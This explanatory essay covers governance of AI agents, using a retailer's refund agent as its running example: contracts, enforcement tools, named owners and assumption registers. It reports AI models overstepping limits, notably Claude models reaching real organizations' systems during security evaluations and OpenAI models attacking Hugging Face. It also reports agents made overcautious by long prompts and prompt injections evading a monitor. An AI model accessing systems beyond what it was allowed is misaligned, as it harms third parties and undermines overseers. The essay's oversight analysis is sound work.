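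The orbiter used flywheels to control which way it pointed, and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the flywheels. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's lopsided solar array. After nine months of small errors, the orbiter passed about 57 km above Mars instead of the planned 226 km, below the 80 km minimum it needed to survive.

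In Meyer's terms, the file broke a postcondition, and the fault lay with the software that wrote it. The specification was clear, but the board found that the developers had not used it properly when they built and tested that software. Apparently, no one had tested the software from end to end either.

Format errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators could see that the figures understated the pushes. They tried to resolve the conflict by e-mail instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, whose purpose some staff did not know. As a result, the discrepancies were still unresolved when the orbiter reached Mars. The orbiter had also been sending back its own figures for the velocity changes, in the right units, but the navigators did not learn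 of them until long after launch. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, blamed an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

The retailer can guard against the same failure with little effort by naming the field "amount_in_cents", sending a 45-cent test refund through the whole chain and confirming that 45 cents arrives. Staff who notice odd totals also need one place to report them, where each report stays open until someone answers it.

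### Free-text handoffs

The orbiter's file had fixed fields, but agents often hand work to each other in ordinary prose, which leaves more to guess. Suppose the complaints agent writes to the payments agent, "Broken kettle, manager's fine with it, please refund the 45 as agreed." The payments agent has to work out which order this is and whether 45 means dollars. It can't tell whether a manager approved the refund or the customer only said so, and "as agreed" refers to a conversation it doesn't have. A language model can fill each gap with a plausible guess, which the next agent then reads as fact.

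A typed schema replaces the prose with a fixed list of fields, each with a type, a unit and permitted values. For a refund, the fields might be the order number, the amount in cents, a reason chosen from a list, the source of each claim (customer, employee or system record), an approval reference and the contract version. Ordinary software can then reject a message without an order number before any model reads it. "Manager's fine with it" can no longer serve as approval, because the approval field accepts only a reference that the payment service can look up.

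A schema cannot establish that the values are true. Reid and colleagues describe agents in the AI Village that mistook an empty file for a contact list. A schema that required only a file name would have accepted that file, but a postcondition requiring it to contain all 93 contacts would have failed immediately.

An interface can also change after both sides have agreed on it. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) presents a program that compares each tool call with a stored, versioned contract. In a test on 45 synthetic cases, the program detected all 35 faults and blocked none of the 10 safe calls, though for three of the faults it only issued a warning. Gupta leaves for later work the case where a service's behaviour changes but its interface doesn't. For example, a payment service could begin to read cents as dollars, so the retailer should repeat its 45-cent test after every update.

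### Tests of formal contracts

The most useful evidence on whether software can hold an agent to a contract comes from Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, checks an agent's tool calls against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Two rules for a refund agent would be, in words:

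- Always: if the agent requests a refund, the amount is at most $50.
- The agent requests no refund until it has checked the policy.

ContrAgent turns each rule into a small state machine that advances with every call. If a call would break a rule, ContrAgent blocks it before it runs and returns a reason, for example that the agent must check the policy first. Each contract also includes an assumption about the environment, such as that the policy service supplies valid authorization data. An operator can then tell whether the agent broke its guarantee or a service failed to supply what the agent needed. The counters cover only one session, so the payment service would still have to track the retailer's daily total.

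Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels, with 40 tasks in each. A written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | (takes 1.96 s) |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
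| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting made the agent overcautious, especially when the procedure was long. With one or two constraints, it completed 87% of the permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed only 18%. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

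The test partly favours contracts by design. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures that determine which tasks count as forbidden, so the results measure enforcement, not whether the rules were right. Even so, in recorded runs of 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs, mainly because no clause covered the rest. The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models probably cope better with long prompts. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

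Limits on total use may reduce performance. Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and three rounds of revision, and once with no token budget and six rounds. With the budget, the agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without it. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 could easily miss a real loss. The monitor gets a model call's token count only when the call ends, so a single call can exceed the budget. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. A payment cap doesn't have this weakness, because the service can check the amount before it pays.

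*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Seven models acted as financial advisers, with and without a contract. The contract checks took under 10 milliseconds per action. Compliance with hard rules, such as not leaking personal data, averaged 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. Compliance with soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone, was lower with contracts, at 82.9% compared with 98.2% without. Bhardwaj argues that the contracts exposed violations that would otherwise have gone unseen. But the same evaluator scored both groups, so better visibility doesn't explain the gap.

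In a follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to a second. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. Suppose each copy fails 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of missions. With this much overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, so a company using the second copy to check the first would gain little protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further detectable difference.

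### Keeping only the letter of the contract

Nobody can write down everything a good customer-service agent should do, and an agent can follow every clause of its contract and still do the job badly. If management rewards quick closures, the refund agent might pay $20 to everyone who complains, including people who are owed $45 and people who are owed nothing. An agent that escalates every case would also comply with its contract. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement that has the wrong terms.

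A contract can meet this objection by limiting harm and leaving success to other measures. Ciliberto and colleagues separate the two in their example of an agent that arranges a family's trip. At all times, the agent must keep spending within €2,000 and may send the passport only to the consulate. A separate clause sets the goal, three nights of hotel bookings and a visa, and releases the agent's fee when it is met. The agent may follow any plan, but before each action it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the constraints, and a small program checks the proof. If the booking and payment tools behave as described, the family can know that the agent can't overspend, even without foreseeing every way it might go wrong.

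The refund agent's limits work the same way. However badly it judges complaints, it can pay out at most $10,000 a day, or $30,000 if nobody notices for three days. The retailer should therefore base the limits on the loss it could bear before someone notices, even if that means employees have to handle some valid refunds on busy days.

This reply covers only the harms that some clause measures. ContrAgent can check an agent's tool calls but not the meaning of what the agent writes. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on recorded prompt injections, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of them only changed what the agent told its user. The refund agent could likewise give a customer false advice about their legal rights without calling the payment service.

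A contract can also have too many clauses. On another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues measured how often Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, completed a task across four attempts without breaking any rule. It scored 0% in all three fields, largely because of one rule that forbade writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. If the retailer's contract treated such a breach like an overpayment, staff would have trouble finding the overpayments among the alarms. Only a few clauses should stop the agent outright, and they should protect money, customer data and anything else the retailer could not easily recover.

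## Giving each boundary a named owner

Under the refund agent's contract, a payment goes to an employee if its status is still unknown after 15 minutes, but the contract doesn't name the employee. Customer service and the payments engineers may each assume the other team is watching that queue, customer service because the fault lies in the payment service and the engineers because every case belongs to a customer. To prevent this, the retailer needs a named owner who is responsible for the boundary and has the power to change or stop what crosses it.

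### What an owner needs

The record should name a person rather than a department, because each member of a department can assume that a colleague will act. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow.

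Organizations can easily test this power instead of assuming the owner has it. Whoever owns the refund payments should be able to lower the $50 cap or halt payments on a Saturday night without first finding an engineer, and should have done so at least once in a drill. Many organizations apparently haven't run such a drill. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (ISACA, 2026).

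An owner also has to know the process. Someone who doesn't know that warehouse staff record returned goods in the evening will misread many of the agent's decisions, and may halt it needlessly or miss a real fault.

Time is harder to provide, because job descriptions rarely include owning an agent. A manager who owns forty agents and gives each one half an hour a week spends twenty hours a week on them. An agent also keeps running while its owner is asleep or on holiday, so the owner needs a deputy with the same powers. At the contract's limit of $10,000 a day, a fault that nobody notices during a two-week holiday could cost $140,000.

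### Results, risk and the on-call phone

One person rarely does all the work of owning an agent. The World Economic Forum's playbook divides it between a deployment owner, who defines the agent's purpose and answers for its results, and an accountable risk owner, who approves its first grant of authority and every expansion. An on-call operations owner supervises the agent while it runs, steps in when it crosses a limit and coordinates the response to incidents. The playbook also gives the deployment owner some of these live duties, so a company has to write down which of the two responds when a problem arises.

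The retailer has a good reason to make different people responsible for results and risk. Its head of customer service wants a short queue, and a higher payment cap would shorten it, but the finance director has to explain the losses. If the head of customer service could accept the risk alone, the person who gains most from a higher cap would also be setting it.

The World Economic Forum lists five decisions that need a named owner in every deployment. "Consequential events" in the fourth row are outputs with a significant effect, such as a payment or a message to a customer. The retailer might assign the decisions like this:

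| Decision | Owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the agent's role and scope | Head of customer service | It pays refunds and gives no advice on warranties |
| Grant and expand its authority | Finance director | The cap per refund stays at $50 over Christmas |
| Assess and accept the risk | Finance director | The company can bear $10,000 of wrong refunds in a day |
| Supervise consequential events | Shift supervisor on duty | Refunds stop for the afternoon after a run of odd claims |
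| Approve material changes in capability, access or context | Finance director | A new model may take over once the engineers have repeated the refund tests |

A small company could give several of these decisions to one person, though it would lose the check that separate people provide. The deployment owner and the risk owner both sign the authorization record before release.

The operations owner and the risk owner will sometimes disagree. For example, the shift supervisor may want to keep refunds flowing on the busiest day of the year when the finance director has just seen a suspicious pattern. The World Economic Forum tells organizations to set an escalation path for cases where value, speed and risk conflict and the two owners cannot agree, but it doesn't specify who makes the decision. It also tells organizations to have staff rehearse escalation under realistic conditions before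 launch.

A sensible default lets either of them stop the agent but requires both to restart it. If they still disagree after a few hours, a named executive above them decides. This default suits refunds because employees can pay them by hand while the agent is stopped. It would be less suitable for a system that is dangerous to stop, such as one that controls a chemical process.

Microsoft has built a similar asymmetry into Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agents' identities and permissions. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, the employee who answers for an agent on the business side can disable it but has to ask its technical owner or an administrator to re-enable it. The documentation previously said that the same employee could do both.

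Responsibility for risk also tends to fall to the technical staff, who understand the system but did not ask for it. Akira Bell, chief information officer of the research company Mathematica, said on a panel reported in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* that colleagues sometimes want her both to make AI easy for them and to own the risk. She replied that "those two can't coexist". A risk owner can only accept a risk if they also have the authority to refuse the deployment.

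### Gaps and overlaps

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she describes two places where control tends to break down when several people or machines control connected processes: boundary areas, where it is unclear who is in charge, and overlap areas, where more than one controller is in charge and their decisions can conflict.

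Leveson's example of a boundary area comes from an iron and steel plant, where accidents were frequent where the work of the blast furnace and transport departments met. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working and stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Leveson also cites a suggestion that such problems increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common boss.

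The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 shows the danger of overlapping authority. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while their onboard collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The crew of the other aircraft, a cargo jet, followed their own system's signal to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, but they would have survived if both crews had followed their onboard systems.

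The retailer's unwatched queue is a gap like the one at the steel plant. The retailer could also have an overlap if two teams can change the daily limit on refunds. A payments engineer sees a fraud alert and cuts the limit from 200 to 50. A customer service manager sees the resulting backlog, assumes a fault and puts the limit back to 200. The fraud continues even though both acted reasonably on what they could see.

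Agents create many such places because they typically combine a supplier's model, another team's tools and a third team's data. The retailer can find the gaps with little effort by separately asking the people on each side of a boundary whom they would call if it failed. There is a gap if each side names the other, and an overlap if each side names itself.

The retailer then has to choose one owner. The best choice is usually someone on the team that runs the enforcement point, because that team can change the limit without asking anyone. For the refund cap, the owner is a named person in payments, who tells customer service before changing it.

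Boundaries with suppliers are more difficult because the retailer can't appoint anyone inside another company. It needs its own owner for the boundary and a named contact at the supplier, and the owner will probably know less about the supplier's system than about the retailer's own. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of a survey of British financial firms, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from other companies. For outside systems, most firms relied instead on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Outside suppliers provided just over half of the systems that mattered most to the firms.

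### When an owner leaves

When an employee resigns, the company closes that person's accounts. But an agent the employee set up may have its own account, in which case it keeps running with the same permissions. The agent is orphaned if nobody has taken over responsibility for it.

Microsoft tries to prevent this in Entra Agent ID by requiring every agent identity to have a human "sponsor" when it is created. Microsoft uses "owner" for an optional technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor is closer to an owner in the ordinary sense, deciding whether the agent is still needed and justifying its access. During a security incident, the sponsor may also judge whether the agent's behaviour is normal and authorize a suspension.

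A compulsory sponsor field does not guarantee that anyone is paying attention. If the person creating an agent names no sponsor, the system usually fills in that person's name. The sponsor can also be a group, whose members all have a sponsor's powers, which can again leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves. *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says that responsibility passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* agrees but warns that the transfer is silent unless the company has set up notifications, so that "no human actively knows they are now responsible". A third page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for departing staff, which suggests that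 it may not happen otherwise. A company that relies on this feature should test it by creating a harmless agent with a test employee as its sponsor, processing that employee as a leaver, and checking the next morning who is responsible and whether that person has been told.

Even a successful transfer changes only the owner's name in the record. The refund agent keeps the same permissions, and the manager who now owns it may know nothing about it. It would be safer to treat the manager as a temporary owner with a deadline. If the manager did not confirm within, say, two weeks that they understand the agent and can stop it, the agent would go back to drafting refunds for an employee to pay.

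Microsoft is also previewing a policy for abandoned agents. According to Entra Diff, the system notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity and disables the agent after 90. This would disable forgotten experiments but not an orphaned refund agent, which is active every day.

Retiring an agent can also leave its tasks without an owner. The World Economic Forum wants organizations to revoke a retired agent's authority, remove its credentials and reassign its tasks to a person or a successor system. If the retailer switched off its refund agent without reassigning its tasks, customers' complaints would keep arriving in a queue that no employee had read for months.

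### Rules that require named responsibility

British finance has the most developed rule of this kind. The UK's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Regulators now approve each senior manager, and a written statement lists that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalize the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information the job requires, which an identity system does not do when it transfers ownership without notice.

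The regime contains no special rules for AI and is unlikely to get any soon. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, reported in July 2026, and Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) expects the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but no new rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The FCA had found firms that deployed AI tools before arranging their governance. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, these firms had no clear route for escalating problems when risks emerged, and adding governance late left gaps in accountability.

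Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act applies to organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble what an owner needs, but they describe the person who supervises the system, who need not be the one who answers for its results. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most of the uses on the Act's list. It probably would not cover a refund agent.

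The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers of the most capable models to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing severe risks, and to give the people responsible enough resources. The executives who run research or product development can own the risks their work creates, but a different executive has to monitor how well they manage those risks. The same separation keeps the retailer's head of customer service from accepting the risk of refunds alone. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties behind it.

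Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) recommends that organizations divide responsibility among their decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends that their contracts specify what outside model developers and toolmakers must do.

None of the three AI instruments requires one named person for each agent, so a company could comply with all of them and still leave a boundary without an owner.

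### How many agents have an owner

Nobody seems to have counted deployed agents and checked whether each has an owner. The available surveys record what people say their organization does, and they usually cover AI in general rather than agents.

The best source without a commercial interest is the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It found that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, meaning their overall arrangements for AI. That person need not know about any particular agent. Most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies, which may reflect a sensible division of work or the kind of overlap Leveson describes.

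In the 2026 edition, most firms reported formal accountability structures, usually with business leaders or executives responsible. But only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's summary, so few of these structures have been tested much. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector.

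Surveys of technical staff in other industries are less reassuring. In ISACA's poll, 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 28% named the board or executives, who are unlikely to monitor individual refunds. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of their organizations hold security or IT responsible, 25% hold developers or engineers responsible, and 18% hold the business or product owners responsible. Another 15% of respondents were unsure. At 43% of the organizations, some agents act through a shared account, which can make it hard to tell which agent acted and who owns it.

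Senior leaders are more confident than ISACA's respondents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that 65% of the 1,754 senior leaders surveyed in December 2026 reported that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Only 32% of ISACA's respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. The questions differed, so the gap proves little, though ISACA's respondents are closer to the work of shutting systems down. EY sells consulting and ISACA sells AI credentials, so both benefit when companies worry about governance.

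### Whether agents need a new kind of management

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." The review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed and 25% disagreed.

Those who agreed mostly cited speed, scale and opacity. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, argued that today's workflows were not built for the pace of AI, so companies will have to redesign them if they want to trace decisions and intervene. Jai Ganesh of the electronics company Harman argued that companies must define which decisions an agent may make and when it must escalate. These thresholds are hard to get right, according to the article.

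Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, disagreed. He argued that managers already delegate to people whose thinking they can't fully predict or control, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of the AI company Instalily.ai went further and called the demand for new oversight models a way to avoid naming one accountable person. He noted that society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems, including nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading.

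The panel is less divided than the percentages make it look. Some of those who disagreed with the proposition were objecting to its mention of holding the AI accountable, because software can't be accountable for anything. Several who agreed also want people to be responsible. Shah's examples of nuclear power and aviation help the other side a little, since both are safe partly because regulators and engineers developed special methods for managing them.

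Dias is probably right that naming an owner requires no new theory, but the owner's routine has to change. An employee who issues a refund by mistake may feel uneasy and mention it, while an agent may repeat the mistake 200 times in a day. At that rate, a manager who checked the agent's work once a week, as they might a new clerk's, would find up to 1,400 mistaken refunds.

### The moral crumple zone

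Shah wants one named person to be accountable, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described how that can go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

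One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

In a later case that is harder to judge, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber's safety practices. Some months earlier the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it had no adequate way to counter the boredom of watching a machine that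 usually works. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but the people who had decided that one person per car was enough had more power to prevent another death.

The retailer could easily create its own crumple zone by making the shift supervisor "owner" of the refund agent, sending them hundreds of cases a day to approve and blaming them when a fraud gets through. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing software company Basware told ITPro that such reviewers will "just click through" and absorb the blame. Wilczek would instead have accountability follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The supervisor would answer for cases they had the time and information to judge, and whoever set the cap and the staffing would answer for the rest.

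Most of the people ITPro quotes are executives at companies that sell software or services, so they have an interest in placing responsibility with the customer's managers. The principle still seems right, though it doesn't fully answer Elish, because nobody at the retailer controls how the model reasons. The finance director can't prevent every wrong refund, whatever formal authority the job carries.

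The finance director can control how much the agent can lose, so it is fair to hold them accountable for that. Under the UK's "reasonable steps" test, managers are similarly accountable for what they did beforehand rather than for every bad result. The finance director is not at fault if the agent wrongly pays $45 for a working kettle, but is at fault if it pays out $200,000 in a day because nobody checked whether its twenty copies shared one limit.

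The same test protects an owner who objects. Suppose the finance director wants to keep the cap at $50 but the chief executive raises it to $500. The record should show both the objection and the decision, and the chief executive's name should replace the finance director's as the owner of that risk.

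## Recording the assumptions behind the arrangement

The finance director who keeps the agent's refund cap at $50 is making assumptions about the rest of the company, such as that all copies of the agent share one daily limit and that the warehouse logs returns every evening. If one of these assumptions stops being true, the retailer can lose money even though nobody has changed the agent, and nothing prompts anyone to look. An assumption register lists the assumptions that a deployment's safety depends on, each with a check, an owner and a sign that it has failed.

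### Why unwritten knowledge fails with an agent

Colleagues usually get by without such a list, because an employee puzzled by a missing return can ask someone who knows the warehouse's routine. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper from Yahoo, relates this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which shows only in their practice and judgement. New employees pick up tacit knowledge over weeks and months by guessing, breaking unstated rules and being corrected by colleagues.

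An agent makes the same mistakes but often can't learn from them. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out that coding agents start every session without memory of how a project is built. Someone therefore has to repeat any correction that nobody wrote down. They add that a person who reads about a folder and finds it missing will ask a colleague, while an agent tends to treat its written instructions as true and may act on them without asking. The refund agent could likewise reject an honest customer's refund at noon because the returned kettle is still on a pallet.

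Outside reviewers can check whether a conclusion follows from what the team wrote, but they can't question a premise the team didn't write down. The team is unlikely to question it either, because everyone on the team already believes it.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4.

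Ariane 5 measured its direction and movement with two identical units, one active and one on standby. Part of the units' software aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

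The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had looked for conversions that could overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned that these values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it built up five times as quickly.

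The value overflowed and the standby unit shut itself down. The active unit, which ran identical software, did the same a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened.

The project partners had agreed at several levels to leave the three variables unprotected, but the board found no reference to the justification in the source code. Amid so much documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The units' supplier followed the specification it had, so this failure differs from that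 of the Mars Climate Orbiter, whose software broke a written specification.

The board recommended that projects tell reviewers about every restriction on a device's use and give justification documents the same attention as code. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done. A single sentence, such as "safe only on Ariane 4's trajectory during the first 40 seconds", might have been enough if the people planning Ariane 5 had been required to read it, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The board acknowledged that the same reviews had caught thousands of other problems.

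### Decision records, assumption nodes and leading indicators

Software teams often write down their reasoning in decision records. Michael Nygard, a software architect, proposed the format in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. Each record takes a page or two and describes one decision, the circumstances behind it, its consequences, and whether it still stands. If the team changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so a newcomer can see what the team once believed and why.

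Tracy Bannon, in *Agents, Architecture, & Amnesia*, a talk for engineers working with AI, also wants the record to include the alternatives and the trigger for revisiting the decision. The trigger matters most for assumptions. Even if Ariane 4's engineers had carefully recorded why they left the variable unprotected, the record would not have helped unless it listed a new trajectory as a reason to reopen the decision.

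Written rules for agents often lack even a stated reason. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them. In a sample classified by an AI model, 74% of the directives in these files came without a reason. Someone who later wants to delete such a rule can't tell whether it still prevents a problem.

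A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these arguments, an assumption is an oval marked "A" attached to the claim or step that relies on it. If the assumption fails, a reviewer can follow the lines to see which conclusions fail with it. But because the argument takes assumptions for granted, the notation doesn't require evidence for them or require anyone to check that they stay true.

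Leveson, the safety engineer who studied gaps and overlaps in control, deals with that in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015). Many industries track general warning signs, such as the number of minor incidents. Leveson argues that the useful signs are specific to each system, and that engineers can find them by listing the assumptions behind its safety and asking how they would notice each one weakening. The method borrows three ideas from a planning technique developed at the RAND Corporation, which fit the refund agent as follows:

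- A shaping action helps keep an assumption true. The retailer could fix the model version in its settings so that an update can't arrive unannounced.
- A hedging action limits the damage if the assumption fails anyway. The $50 cap does this for every mistaken belief about customers' honesty.
- A signpost is a point at which someone must check the assumption again, such as the week before Christmas, when temporary staff take over in the warehouse.

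Leveson also advises choosing which assumptions to watch by whether they could fail rather than how likely they are to fail, because people are poor at estimating likelihood and tend to dismiss what they have never seen.

### The refund agent's register

The retailer's register could start with the five lines below. The names, numbers and times are illustrative.

| Assumption | Reason for believing it | Owner | Check | Sign of failure | Action |
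|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse logs each return by 9 p.m. on the day it arrives | An evening shift does only this | Warehouse manager | Each week, compare courier and warehouse times for 50 returns | More than two logged late | The agent escalates every case that depends on a return |
| All copies of the agent share one daily count | Engineers tested two copies together before launch | Payments lead | Each night, compare the count with the bank's record | The totals differ | Stop the agent's payments |
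| Few customers send forged photos of damage | Staff found three forgeries among last year's 1,000 photo claims | Finance director | Each month, ask 50 randomly chosen claimants to send the item back | More than five don't | Require the item before any refund |
| The agent runs on the model that the retailer tested | The supplier promises 30 days' notice of changes | Engineering lead | Each day, compare the version in the log with the approved one | Any difference | The agent returns to drafting refunds |
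| An employee sees each escalated case within four hours | Two people watch the queue until midnight | Shift supervisor | Software measures the age of the oldest case | A case older than four hours | Add staff, or pause the agent |

The reason column shows what could break each assumption. A warehouse manager who wants to cut the evening shift has no reason to think about refunds unless the register connects the two and the manager owns that line. The column also shows where the evidence for an assumption is weak. Last year's forgery count dates from when employees read every claim, and customers may behave differently once they learn that software pays claims. Ariane 5's engineers also relied on a good record under earlier conditions.

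The register should stay short enough for its owners to read. One test for including an assumption is whether the company could lose money or data it couldn't easily recover if the assumption were false.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Even an AI laboratory can leave an important assumption unchecked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises, in which the models had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

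Both companies assumed the environment was sealed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them, and neither noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs. Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, so the assumption had been wrong at least some of the time for about six months.

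Either company could have checked whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic lists checks such as validating every route to the internet before an evaluation, monitoring the logs in real time, and reading transcripts or network records more thoroughly. A register entry would state the assumption that the machines cannot reach the internet and name one owner. The check would be to try connecting from inside the evaluation environment before each run. Any traffic to a public address would show that the assumption had failed, and the run would be stopped.

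Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. Testers should now verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and have a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes beyond them. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim that there is no access is false and may lead a model to conclude that whatever it has reached must be part of the simulation.

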